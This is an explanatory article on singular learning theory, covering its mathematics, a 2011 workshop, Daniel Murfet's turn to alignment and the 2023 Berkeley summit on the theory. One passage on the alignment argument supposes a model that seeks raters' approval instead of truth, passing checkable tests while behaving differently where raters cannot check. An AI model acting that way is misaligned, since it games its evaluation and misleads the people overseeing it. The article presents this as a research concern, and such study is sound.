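# Workshops that brought mathematicians into singular learning theory and developmental interpretability

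## What singular learning theory is and why alignment researchers took an interest

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of statistics that uses algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations, to explain how models such as neural networks learn from data. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded it around 2000, and for about twenty years few people other than Watanabe and his students and collaborators worked on it. In June and July 2023, a two-week summit in Berkeley, California, presented SLT to researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems, including those more capable than people, to do what people intend. The summit also introduced the mathematicians to alignment. A nonprofit called Timaeus formed that October to apply SLT to alignment, and in 2026 it merged into another nonprofit, Resolution.

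In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, the announcement of the Berkeley meeting, Shaowei Lin (2023) described the motive as the hope that, if SLT can explain what happens during learning, people may be able to align the resulting AI.

### Models, loss and the posterior

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights on its connections, written together as a list w of length d. Given w and an input x, the network assigns a probability p(y|x,w) to each possible output y. The loss L(w) is the average of −log p(y|x,w) over the distribution the data come from, so it is low when the network gives high probability to the outputs that actually occur. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses in practice, are both of this kind. Computing L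 exactly would require all possible examples, so in practice people use the training loss Lₙ, the same average over the n examples they have.

A Bayesian statistician starts from a prior φ(w), which spreads probability over the parameters before any data arrive, and updates it to the posterior, which is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)). Parameters that fit the data badly lose probability exponentially fast as n grows. In SLT, "learning" means this shift of probability as examples accumulate. Engineers instead run stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which keeps a single setting of the weights and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. Almost every theorem in SLT is about the posterior, and how far the results carry over to SGD is an open question.

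### Why neural networks are singular

Most of classical statistics assumes that different parameters give different distributions. It also assumes that the Fisher information matrix, which records how fast the distribution changes in each parameter direction, is positive definite, meaning that this rate is never zero. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if it meets both conditions and singular if it does not. Fitting a straight line to points is a regular problem. Near the best parameter, the loss is shaped like a bowl, quadratic in every direction, and the posterior approaches a bell curve that narrows around that parameter as the amount of data grows.

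Neural networks break both assumptions. Many of them consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out doesn't change the function the network computes. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) showed that for feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher information matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights, so the classical theory doesn't apply at any of them.

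In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan suggested roughly that if rescaling were the only source of degeneracy, one could factor it out and ignore it. Murfet, a University of Melbourne mathematician who works on SLT and deep learning, agreed that the generic symmetries are dull. He was interested in how different regions of the parameter space are degenerate to different degrees and in different ways, because they hold qualitatively different solutions to the same problem.

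Even a very small network can have the kind of singularity that requires new mathematics. A singularity is a point where a set defined by equations is not smooth. For example, a network with one input x and two weights in sequence has output w₁·w₂·x. If the correct output is always zero, the network is perfect whenever w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0, so the perfect parameters form two crossing lines. At most points on these lines, the weights can move in one direction without changing the function. At the crossing they can move in either of two directions, but moving in both at once changes the function. The crossing is a singularity, and no quadratic bowl approximates the loss well near it.

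### Measuring complexity by volume

The traditional measure of a model's complexity is its number of parameters, which is a poor measure when many of the parameters can vary freely at no cost. Watanabe's replacement is a question about volume. Take all the parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than some small ε. How fast does the volume of that set shrink as ε goes to zero? Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, a review of two decades of results, gives the general law:

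V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and all logarithms are natural. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the positive integer m is its multiplicity. Geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many parameters do nearly as well as the best one.

Two examples on the same square, with w₁ and w₂ each running from −1 to 1, show the difference. In the first, the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², the shape that a regular model with two parameters would give. This is below ε on a disc of radius √ε, which has area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

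Now let the excess loss be w₁²w₂². Up to a constant factor, this is the loss of the two-weight network above. It is below ε wherever |w₁w₂| is below √ε, a cross-shaped region that hugs both axes. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, any w₂ up to 1 will do as long as w₁ is below √ε, which makes a strip of area √ε. For larger w₁ the limit on w₂ is √ε/w₁, and integrating that from √ε to 1 adds √ε·log(1/√ε). With four such quarters the total area is

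4√ε · (1 + log(1/√ε))

Since log(1/√ε) is half of −log ε, the leading part is 2√ε·(−log ε), and so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross has an area of about 0.22, roughly 700 times as large. At ε = 0.00000001, the ratio is about 130,000. Both models have two parameters, so the parameter count does not reflect this difference.

For a regular model, λ is d/2, half the number of parameters. For a singular model it is smaller, provided the prior is positive at the degenerate points. In the simplest singular cases, λ is still half of a count. Murfet's example on AXRP is a loss in ten variables that is a sum of eight squares, which leaves two directions free, so λ is 8/2 = 4. In general, λ can't be found by counting like this. Lau and colleagues give the example w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ is 1/4, so 2λ, the nearest thing to an "effective number of parameters",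 need not be a whole number. They also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters well enough to halve the error, once the error is small.

The coefficient depends on the data as well as the model. Murfet and colleagues stress that in a singular model λ rises with the complexity of the true distribution relative to the model, whereas in a regular model it stays at d/2 regardless of the true distribution. Restricting the volume to a small ball around a particular parameter, such as the weights of a trained network, gives the local learning coefficient (LLC). Lau and colleagues defined the LLC and developed a way to estimate it, and most of the later experiments use it.

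### The free energy formula and phase transitions

Volume matters to a Bayesian because the posterior weighs regions of parameters, and a region can earn its weight by fitting well or by being large. The free energy sums up both. It is minus the logarithm of the total weight,

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

so that low free energy goes with high posterior probability. Watanabe's central result is that for large n

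F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n,

where L is the loss at the best parameter. A rough argument shows where the terms come from. Once the best loss is taken out as a factor exp(−nL), the rest of the integrand is close to 1 where the excess loss is below about 1/n, and it dies away quickly beyond that. So the integral is roughly exp(−nL) times V(1/n). Put ε = 1/n into the volume law, take minus the logarithm, and the formula appears. (The full statement has further terms that stay bounded as n grows, and a random part, because the data are random.)

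In a regular model the second term becomes (d/2) log n, and the formula turns into the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have long used to choose between models. The derivation of that criterion assumes a regular model, so it does not carry over to deep networks. Murfet and colleagues point out that if one applied it to them anyway, d is so large that one should almost never choose a network over something smaller. With λ in place of d/2, the penalty can be far lower. Under the theory's conditions, the average error of Bayesian predictions on new data also depends on λ, exceeding the best possible error by about λ/n.

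The formula becomes more interesting when one applies it to separate regions of one model's parameter space. Each region has its own best loss and its own λ, and nearly all the posterior probability goes to whichever has the lowest free energy. Suppose a simple region and an accurate region compete. The simple one has loss higher by 0.01 and λ lower by 2. Its higher loss costs it 0.01·n in free energy, while the other's greater complexity costs 2 log n. Ignoring the remaining terms:

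| Examples n | Cost of higher loss (simple region) | Cost of higher λ (accurate region) | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.0 | 12.4 | about 1,700 to 1 for the simple region |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 13.8 | about 45 to 1 for the simple region |
| 1,460 | 14.6 | 14.6 | about even |
| 2,000 | 20.0 | 15.2 | about 120 to 1 for the accurate region |
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 16.0 | about 1.2 million to 1 for the accurate region |

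The linear term starts out smaller than the logarithmic one but must eventually overtake it. Around the crossing, near n = 1,460, the posterior moves almost entirely from one region to the other. This is a Bayesian phase transition. In a singular model, Bayesian learning can stay with one kind of solution for a long while and then jump to another that is more complex and more accurate. This doesn't happen in a regular model, where the posterior is a bell curve that only narrows.

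The formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data, but a phase transition happens at some finite n. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call this a fundamental tension in the account. The neglected terms matter. In the example above, a constant difference of 1 in free energy moves the switch by about 115 examples, and nobody can usually compute those constants for a real network. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a predicted transition occurs, as Chen and colleagues did for one very small network.

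They also distinguish Bayesian transitions from dynamical ones, which are sudden changes that occur while SGD trains a single network. No theorem links the two. The posterior can jump between regions that are far apart or separated by a high loss barrier, while SGD moves in small steps and may never get from one to the other.

### What resolution of singularities does in the proof

The rough argument for the free energy formula assumed the volume law. Proving that law is the hard part, and the proof uses algebraic geometry. Watanabe describes two obstacles. First, there is no evident way to measure the volume of the low-loss set near a singularity. Second, the training loss differs from the true loss by random noise, and controlling that noise involves dividing it by the square root of the excess loss, which gives 0/0 on the set of perfect parameters.

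Both obstacles disappear in the right coordinates. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that singularities always have a resolution: a change of coordinates, possibly a complicated one, after which the set looks locally like coordinate axes or planes crossing at right angles. For SLT this means that the excess loss, however tangled it was, becomes a plain product of powers, u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)⋯, in the new coordinates u. The factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume, multiplied by the prior, becomes a product of powers u₁^(h₁)·u₂^(h₂)⋯ too, apart from a positive factor that does no harm. The learning coefficient can then be read off from the exponents. It is the smallest value of

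(hⱼ + 1) / (2kⱼ)

over all the coordinates with kⱼ above zero, and over all the local patches that the new coordinates need. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates that attain the smallest value in a single patch.

The formula agrees with the earlier examples. The loss w₁²w₂² is already a product of powers, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both coordinates. Each coordinate gives 1/2, so λ = 1/2, and m = 2 because two coordinates give that value. The loss w₁² + w₂² is a sum, so it needs new coordinates. In polar coordinates, the loss becomes r² and the area element gains a factor of r, so k = 1 and h = 1. The formula then gives λ = (1+1)/2 = 1, which matches the result from the disc. Hironaka's method repeats a similar algebraic step, the blow-up, as many times as the singularity requires.

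To derive the formula, Watanabe considers the integral of the excess loss raised to a power z, as a function of z. In the new coordinates this breaks up into integrals of the form ∫u^(2kz+h) du from 0 to 1. Each equals 1/(2kz + h + 1), which diverges at z = −(h+1)/(2k). The divergence nearest zero is at z = −λ, and the volume law follows by a standard transform. The new coordinates also make the noise manageable. In them, the numerator and denominator of the 0/0 ratio share a common factor, which cancels, and what remains converges to a well-behaved Gaussian process as n grows.

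A singularity has many possible resolutions, but all of them give the same λ and m. λ was familiar to algebraic geometers because it is the real-number counterpart of the log canonical threshold, an established quantity in complex geometry. The general theorem guarantees that λ exists and is rational, but finding its value for a particular model requires working out a resolution for that model's loss. Murfet said on AXRP that each model tended to take one PhD student and some serious algebraic geometry. Over the years, Watanabe's school and others did this for mixture models, Boltzmann machines, hidden Markov models, matrix factorisation and several kinds of network. A geometer who had never trained a neural network could work on the next case as a problem about a function and its zeros.

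Researchers are still working out new cases. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) treats models with two dimensions. For wide neural networks, *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) derives an upper bound on λ that grows more slowly than the network's width, and hence more slowly than its number of parameters. The theorems require the loss to be analytic (locally equal to a power series), which a network of ReLU units does not guarantee. They also require the loss's random fluctuations to stay in proportion to its excess over the minimum. Lau and colleagues admit that it is unclear how reasonable this last condition is for real data.

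### The argument for relevance to alignment

In its simplest form, the argument is that training data shape the structure that forms inside a network, and that this structure determines what the network does on inputs unlike those it trained on. A theory of how the structure forms might therefore let researchers predict when trained behaviour will fail to carry over to such inputs.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument at length. It starts from the claim that the main alignment techniques all work through data. Fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains it on people's preferences between answers. Neither technique writes the desired behaviour into the network directly, and two networks can do equally well on the same data while computing their answers in different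 ways. Suppose raters reward a model for correct answers to questions they can check. A model that aims at the truth and a model that aims at the raters' approval would earn the same scores. They would behave differently on questions the raters cannot check, which is where people would most want to rely on the model. More testing of the same kind would not distinguish them, because both would pass.

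SLT adds a mechanism to this general worry. In the earlier example of two competing regions, suppose the accurate region holds the intended behaviour and the simple one holds a shortcut that complies on most of the training examples. The intended behaviour then fits the data best, but at 1,000 examples the posterior still favours the shortcut by 45 to 1. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that a perfect specification is not enough, because learning from finite data can produce a simplification of what the designers asked for.

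The switching point depends on how much the two behaviours differ in loss, so modern systems may not reach it even though they train on vastly more than 1,000 examples. If the behaviours differ only in rare situations, the gap may be tiny. With a gap of one billionth and the same difference in λ, the switch would come near 49 billion examples. The weaker point in the argument is the premise that the intended behaviour is the more complex one, which the mathematics neither supports nor contradicts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support it by saying that human values involve many contingent rules, edge cases and fine distinctions, and that a cruder heuristic could stand in for these most of the time. This is plausible, but no one has measured it.

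Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, approached alignment from singular learning theory and listed three difficulties that singularities cause. First, many parameters give the same function, so nobody can tell by inspecting them whether the machine has learned what its designer intended. Second, for the same reason, individual parameters have no fixed meaning, so a designer has no sensible way to express prior knowledge about them. Third, the posterior jumps between regions as data accumulate, which makes it hard to diagnose whether learning is going wrong. Watanabe does not suggest designing the singularities away, because the layered structure that causes them also makes networks good at learning.

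Murfet's version on AXRP concerns what happens when conditions change. Some patterns in data, such as arithmetic, explain many different observations, and training may embed them deeply in a model. The patterns that alignment training adds may be shallower. If so, a model could keep its abilities but lose its good behaviour when the data shift, for example from training to deployment. Murfet hoped that SLT could eventually provide ways to measure which structures are deep and which are fragile, but said that this was a motivating story without much support yet.

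All of these arguments depend on the posterior resembling what SGD produces. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that most results in SLT are about Bayesian inference, and that the parameters SGD finds need not be the ones the posterior makes most probable. They also respond to the broader objection that alignment can do without theory, as machine learning largely has. They point out that engineers built steam engines by tinkering, but that safety came to require thermodynamics as pressures rose and boilers killed people. The comparison makes it plausible that alignment will need some theory, but gives no particular reason to think that theory will be SLT.

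The other doubt is that the inner workings of large networks may be too complicated to understand. In response, they point to the interpretable structure that researchers have already found in language models, but grant that the degree of understanding needed for safety may still be out of reach. Lin likewise wrote in the announcement that understanding how knowledge forms inside an AI system "will not solve AI alignment on its own", though serious progress would probably need a breakthrough there.

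## How the theory reached alignment researchers before the summit

When Murfet started reading about SLT, few people were working on it, and most of them were in Japan. On AXRP, he told Filan of one exception, Shaowei Lin, who had written a doctorate at Berkeley with Bernd Sturmfels, a specialist in the use of algebraic geometry in statistics. The field had many results, and Murfet thought there were dozens of papers on models other than neural networks, but few people in machine learning read them. In June 2023, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (Carroll, 2023) listed only two research groups working on SLT, Watanabe's at the Tokyo Institute of Technology and Murfet's in Melbourne.

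### The 2011 workshop

Lin explained the theory to statisticians years before alignment researchers took an interest. In September 2011, Lin (2011) introduced Watanabe's book to an audience at McGill University in Montreal and presented new algebraic methods for discrete and Gaussian models. The idea was to take the polynomials whose common zeros are the parameters that give the true distribution, and find coordinates that turn those polynomials into products of powers. This is easier than doing the same for the loss, which contains logarithms.

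Three months later, from 12 to 16 December 2011, geometers and statisticians attended a workshop on SLT at the American Institute of Mathematics in California. Sturmfels and Watanabe organised it with Russell Steele, a statistician at McGill. The institute announced it with sponsorship from the US National Science Foundation and gave the location as Palo Alto, but the institute's later page gives San Jose.

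On that later page, the American Institute of Mathematics' *Singular learning theory*, the organisers complained that statisticians had not absorbed the large body of published work on SLT and rarely even cited it. They wanted to teach resolution of singularities to statisticians and computer scientists, and to collect the open problems in geometry that complicated statistical models raise. They also hoped to write core materials that both sides could read. The problems on their agenda were about model selection (choosing among statistical models by weighing fit against complexity), not AI safety. For example, they asked how Watanabe's criteria relate to older ones and how well they work when data are limited.

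*AIM 2011 Singular Learning Theory slides* lists ten speakers, two a day. Watanabe, Lin and Miki Aoyagi spoke about the theory. Anton Leykin showed how to compute learning coefficients with Macaulay2, a computer algebra program. Martyn Plummer lectured on Bayesian model selection and Alexander Schliep on model selection in bioinformatics.

Lin's talk on the first day shows what the geometers had to offer. In the slides, Lin (2011), in *Singular Learning Theory*, began with a problem that needs no statistics: for large N, approximate

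Z(N) = ∫∫ (1 − x²y²)^(N/2) dx dy

over the square where x and y run from 0 to 1. The textbook method treats the integrand as a bell curve around its peak, and in two dimensions that would make the integral shrink like 1/N. But this integrand has no single peak. It equals 1 along both axes, and near them it behaves like exp(−N·x²y²/2), so the relevant shape is the crossing that appeared in the two-weight network, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The integral therefore shrinks only like (log N)/√N. At N = 1,000,000, leaving constants aside, that is about 0.014, where the bell curve would suggest 0.000001.

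The institute lists two papers as arising from the workshop, one by Sturmfels on the geometry of higher-order Markov chains and Watanabe's 2013 paper on the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). The free energy formula contains λ, and finding λ normally requires a resolution of singularities. Watanabe solved this practical problem by flattening the posterior, replacing exp(−nLₙ(w)) with exp(−βnLₙ(w)), where β = 1/log n, and then averaging the total loss nLₙ over parameters drawn from the flattened posterior.

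The volume law shows why this works. Ignoring the multiplicity and the noise, the chance of drawing a parameter with excess loss near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1)·exp(−βnε). The mean of that distribution is λ/(βn). Multiplying by n and substituting β = 1/log n gives λ log n, so the average is about nL + λ log n. These are the two leading terms of the free energy, and the calculation doesn't require resolving any singularities. Murfet told Filan that statisticians now widely use the WBIC in place of the older criterion. Lau and colleagues later built their estimator of the LLC on the same idea, so alignment researchers eventually depended on a product of the 2011 meeting.

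There is less evidence that the workshop enlarged the community. By July 2012 Lin and Steele had joint work to present at Stanford, and *Studying Model Asymptotics with Singular Learning Theory* (Lin 2012) relates that work to the penalties that statisticians use to keep regressions simple. But Lin had spoken at Steele's university before the workshop, so the two may well have known each other already. The workshop's organisers had complained of a scattered literature, and the organisers of MPI CBG's *Singular Learning Theory Days*, a conference in Dresden in October 2026, still described the work as dispersed across several communities.

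### How Murfet came to the subject

Murfet is an algebraic geometer by training. He spent decades on derived categories, an abstract tool of that field, and on the mathematics of string theory, then some years on linear logic, which keeps track of how often a proof uses each assumption. His University of Melbourne profile lists papers on matrix factorisations, which geometers use to study the singularities of a function's zero set. These are not the statistical models of the same name. He was therefore already familiar with singularities but had to learn statistics.

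Friends and colleagues from UCLA, where Murfet had been a postdoctoral researcher, got him to pay attention to deep learning between about 2012 and 2014. He followed it as a spectator for some years, until two results led him to conclude that it might have real scientific content. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and an early paper on scaling laws by Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that the error of neural networks falls predictably as the training data grow. Murfet then looked for a way to study deep learning with the mathematics he knew.

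That search led him to Watanabe's *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009). He told Filan that the book seemed "designed to nerd-snipe me", because it promised that geometry was useful for statistics. At first he thought this couldn't be true. He put the book away, looked at other things and eventually came back to it.

He then read it with students, partly through metauni, an online community that holds seminars inside Roblox, a platform for building and playing games. MUMS, the student mathematics and statistics society at Melbourne, credits the metauni world to Murfet, Billy Price, James Clift and Lucas Cantor. Billy Snikkers, a co-founder and the chief software engineer, programmed its shared blackboards, which stay in place so that later visitors can read a seminar's working. One regular seminar worked through Watanabe's theory and was still on metauni's schedule in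 May 2025.

Melbourne students were soon writing theses on SLT. Carroll's bibliography lists four from October 2021 to October 2022, by Carroll, Tom Waring, Spencer Wong and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts. By 2022, Melbourne had a working group on SLT with its own teaching, and people elsewhere could learn from the seminars because they were online.

### An email about alignment

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later helped organise the summit, made the link to alignment when he wrote to Murfet to ask how the theory might apply to it. Murfet thinks he ignored the first email, and told Filan that he doesn't get to every message. Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, and Murfet replied that SLT was not useful for alignment.

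Murfet said so because the alignment research he could most easily follow as a mathematician seemed far from statistical learning theory as he knew it. That research was already mathematical, and included work by Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, who study idealised reasoners and agents. SLT also had a gap, since nobody knew whether Bayesian learning resembled what SGD does. In 2024 he still thought the initial scepticism had been appropriate.

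Murfet changed his mind by reading more about the alignment problem when he was already convinced that AI would keep improving. He believed that progress came from something universal about learning, which simple scaling could exploit, and did not depend on a long run of clever engineering. He had known a version of the alignment problem for years from the books of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote about the difficulty of controlling machines that pursue goals. He had considered the problem serious but not pressing because AI didn't work, and he did not at first revisit that view when he came to think that AI would work. He credits Gietelink Oldenziel with making him notice the conflict, and Farrugia-Roberts, the person around him who cared most about alignment, with many of the conversations that followed.

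Murfet's second consideration was about mathematics itself. He did mathematics as a contribution to a collective human effort to understand the world. He thought of each result as a small brick in a wall, one that someone else might have laid decades later, and his work brought that moment forward. For example, if a theorem would otherwise be proved in thirty years, but machines will be able to prove it in ten, proving it now brings it forward by ten years instead of thirty, so the work is worth less by this measure. Murfet imagined systems that would do it all "for $.05 of electricity and in 20 seconds". The more he believed in scaling laws, the harder he found it to carry on with his old research.

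This argument would persuade only someone with Murfet's motive. A mathematician who works for the pleasure of understanding a proof loses nothing if a machine could have found it first. The argument also doesn't point to alignment in particular, since it only lowers the value of mathematical research. But Murfet had already moved most of the way, from pure geometry to the geometry of learning machines, and he described the last step to alignment as not a big one. Taking that step let him use his training on a problem that did not become less important as AI improved.

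By Murfet's account, he was moved only by reading and by conversations with people he knew or who had sought him out. No conference or workshop played a part. Filan, on the alignment side, also learned of the theory through conversation. He first heard of it when Jesse Hoogland, who had a background in statistical physics, brought it up at an Effective Altruism Global conference, and he told Hoogland to follow his dreams. He decided to take a week off for the summit's lectures only after several other people had mentioned the theory.

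This suggests that the summit brought together people who had already become interested through individual contact. Its announcement, *Singularities against the singularity* (2023), named five speakers: Murfet, Susan Wei, Lin, Gietelink Oldenziel and Hoogland. Murfet and Wei had published on SLT together, and Lin was the only one of the five who had also spoken at the 2011 workshop.

It is less clear how far the lesson extends to other mathematicians. Murfet already believed that AI would become powerful and that controlling it was a real problem, so Gietelink Oldenziel only had to connect the two beliefs. Someone who held neither might have said no and left it there. There is also no count of the mathematicians who received similar emails and never replied. *Announcing Timaeus* (2023) nonetheless presents SLT as a way for established scientists to move into alignment, and describes the organisation's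 plan to bring them in through concrete projects.

### The texts that alignment researchers read

The theory spread further through LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of alignment takes place. Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel posted a series there, *Singular Learning Theory*, which includes an interview with Murfet and takes its list of canonical references from the metauni seminar. In a 2023 funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, they wrote with Murfet and Stan van Wingerden that the series had introduced the alignment community to SLT's potential. The four were asking for money on the strength of this record, but Filan's memory of first hearing about the theory from Hoogland fits their account.

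Its best-known introduction is Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, written in the winter 2022 cohort of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with alignment mentors. Hoogland argued that training settles in valleys of the loss with level floors, and that the singularities of the floor determine how well the network generalises to new data. A common explanation had credited broad, flat basins instead. The post was bold about the theory's promise, and its title and tone were meant to attract readers, but it also listed objections frankly. Hoogland's biggest doubt was how Bayesian inference relates to SGD. He also noted that Watanabe's "generalisation error" is not quite what machine learning engineers mean by the term. He dismissed the problem that ReLU networks are not analytic.

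Hoogland's text, which introduced SLT to outsiders, came from the same small group. He thanked Murfet, Gietelink Oldenziel and Edmund Lau for comments, and acknowledged a deep debt to Carroll's thesis and the metauni seminars.

Murfet contributed a document called the "SLT for Alignment Plan", which the Manifund applicants describe as the first proposal of developmental interpretability and trace to metauni. It sketched how SLT might connect with mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out which algorithms the parts of a trained network run. Murfet told Filan that his preliminary ideas, from around the middle of 2023, were based on an analogy with developmental biology. Biologists understand an organism partly by watching it grow from an embryo. If networks also acquire their structure in stages, researchers could study each piece as it forms, using the phase transitions of SLT to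 find where to look. He called this "quite a speculative proposal" at the time. Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students developed it, and the public version, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), came out after the summit.

Carroll wrote the fullest technical introduction. A grant from the Long Term Future Fund supported the work, and Murfet supervised and edited it. The opening post and four chapters came out between 16 and 24 June 2023, the last on the day the in-person part of the summit began. Carroll assumed readers knew basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus but not algebraic geometry, and warned at the start that the theorems were proved but their application to alignment was still speculative.

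The series grew out of a master's thesis that, according to Carroll's *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, found phase transitions in the posterior of small two-layer ReLU networks. Carroll gradually changed the true distribution, rather than adding data, and watched the posterior move from one kind of solution to another. In some cases the slope of the free energy jumped at the switch, which physicists call a first-order transition. In others the slope stayed continuous and only its rate of change jumped, a second-order transition. This gave alignment readers a worked example of the behaviour that Murfet's plan aimed to find in larger networks.

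Some of them were unconvinced that the geometry was necessary. One commenter pointed out that a computer stores a network's weights as a finite string of bits, so one can count how many strings compute each function. A function's probability is then proportional to that count multiplied by exp(−β × loss), with β a positive constant, which favors functions that many strings compute. The count captures the same trade-off between volume and fit as SLT, but on its own it does not give the rate at which the weight of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as data accumulate. λ measures this rate, which determines when the posterior switches. The commenter's argument also assumed that SGD settles on each string with a probability that depends only on its loss, which is close to the assumption Hoogland had said he doubted most.

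## The Berkeley summit of June and July 2023

Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, Murfet and van Wingerden organised the summit. In *Singularities against the singularity*, they said they aimed to familiarise alignment researchers with SLT, start new collaborations and develop tools based on the theory. The Topos Institute, a centre for mathematical research in Berkeley, streamed the first week's lectures, and Lin announced the summit on the institute's blog two days before it opened.

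Registration was free, and anyone could follow online. The organisers had some accommodation for people who came to Berkeley, but warned that it might already be full. Neither they nor Lin said what it cost.

### Dates and venue

The organisers first announced a two-week seminar in Berkeley, then edited the announcement to split the seminar into an online part, from Monday 19 to Friday 23 June, and an in-person part, from Saturday 24 June to Sunday 2 July. Lin gave the closing date as 1 July. The organisers' date is more likely to be right, because they listed a weekend hackathon after the second week's programme, and that weekend fell on 1 and 2 July. But both announcements predate the event, so the plan could still have changed.

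The venue is less certain. The organisers named the Rose Garden Inn. Lin also named the inn in the summary at the top of the post, but further down put the second week at "Atlantis", 2401 Piedmont Avenue. The inn has slightly better support because it appears in both announcements. The summit may also have used both places, with visitors sleeping at the inn and walking to Atlantis for the talks, or it may have moved at the last moment.

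### The Primer

The organisers called the first week "the Primer" and designed it for people with the equivalent of an undergraduate degree in a technical subject such as computer science, mathematics or physics. They listed its topics as thermodynamics, catastrophe theory, algebraic geometry and SLT, followed by sessions on experiments and introductions to alignment and mechanistic interpretability. The recorded lectures are divided into numbered tracks, including Physics, SLT Low and SLT High. Judging by the lectures whose content is known, SLT Low covered the technical tools used in the proofs and SLT High covered the concepts.

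It made sense for the organisers to list physics first, because much of SLT's vocabulary comes from it. The second physics lecture, listed at 76 minutes on the video index page *understanding phase transition in statistical mechanics*, covered statistical mechanics, free energy, phases and phase transitions. In statistical mechanics, a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). The posterior has the same form, with the loss as the energy and 1/n as the temperature, so adding data works like cooling. As a system cools, it goes from spending most of its time in the most numerous kind of state to settling into the states of lowest energy, which is why water freezes. Similarly, the posterior moves from large regions to accurate ones as data is added.

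The third physics lecture, 80 minutes long in another page of the same index, was about singularities and nonlinear dynamics. Catastrophe theory belongs to this area. It studies how a smooth change in conditions can make a system jump. In a standard example, a ball rests in one of two valleys of the curve

x⁴/4 − x²/2 + bx.

Suppose the ball is in the right-hand valley and b slowly rises from below zero. The left-hand valley becomes deeper as soon as b passes 0, but the ball stays where it is because a ridge still separates the valleys. The ball rolls across only when b reaches about 0.385, where the right-hand valley flattens out and vanishes. At that moment the curvature under the ball is zero, so no quadratic bowl describes the curve there.

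A posterior based on plenty of data would have moved at b = 0, because it depends on both valleys at once. SGD behaves much more like the ball, so this one-variable example shows the difference between Bayesian and dynamical transitions. The organisers took catastrophe theory seriously as a model for their own work. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, they acknowledged a debt to the theory's founder, René Thom, for a book on how form develops in living things, which they called inspiring but controversial.

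### A lecture on the proof

The fourth SLT Low lecture explained how to derive the free energy formula. Leon Lang, a doctoral student in AI safety at the University of Amsterdam, wrote out the argument on the lecture's fourteenth slide.

The slide starts from the integral inside the free energy, known as the evidence, which Bayesians compare when they choose between models. Leaving out the random noise and a factor common to all models, it is

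Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw,

where K(w) is the excess loss at w. For a singular model this is very hard to compute directly. The lecture's answer was to compute a different integral and work back.

The first step is to sort the parameters by their excess loss. Let v(t) be the density of prior probability at excess loss t, which physicists call a density of states. The evidence then becomes an integral over one variable, ∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt, which is the Laplace transform of v. Knowing v is therefore enough to find the evidence, however many parameters the model has.

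But v is hard to find too, so the second step takes its Mellin transform, ∫ t^z v(t) dt. Undoing the sorting turns this into ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw, the zeta function of the model, which resolution of singularities makes manageable. Inverting the Mellin transform then gives v, and the Laplace transform of v gives the evidence.

The two-weight network shows the whole route. Its excess loss is w₁²w₂² up to a constant, and suppose that the prior is uniform over the square from −1 to 1. The zeta function splits into two identical factors:

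ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1) · 1/(2z + 1) = 1/(2z + 1)²

This is infinite at z = −1/2, and the square makes it a double pole. Inverting the Mellin transform gives v(t) = −log t / (4√t), and the Laplace transform of that is, for large n,

Z(n) ≈ 0.443 · (log n + 1.96) / √n.

The negative logarithm of this is ½ log n − log log n, plus terms that stay bounded. The pole's location gives λ = 1/2, and its order gives m = 2. At n = 1,000 the evidence is about 0.124, compared with about 0.0008 for the regular bowl w₁² + w₂² on the same square. If both models fitted the data equally well, a Bayesian would prefer the two-weight network by about 160 to 1.

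The bowl needs a blow-up first. In the part of the square where w₂ is no larger in size than w₁, set w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²) and the area element gains a factor |u|. The integral over u is then

∫ |u|^(2z+1) du = 1/(z + 1),

taken from −1 to 1. It is infinite at z = −1, so λ = 1, as with polar coordinates. The rest of the square works in the same way with the two weights swapped.

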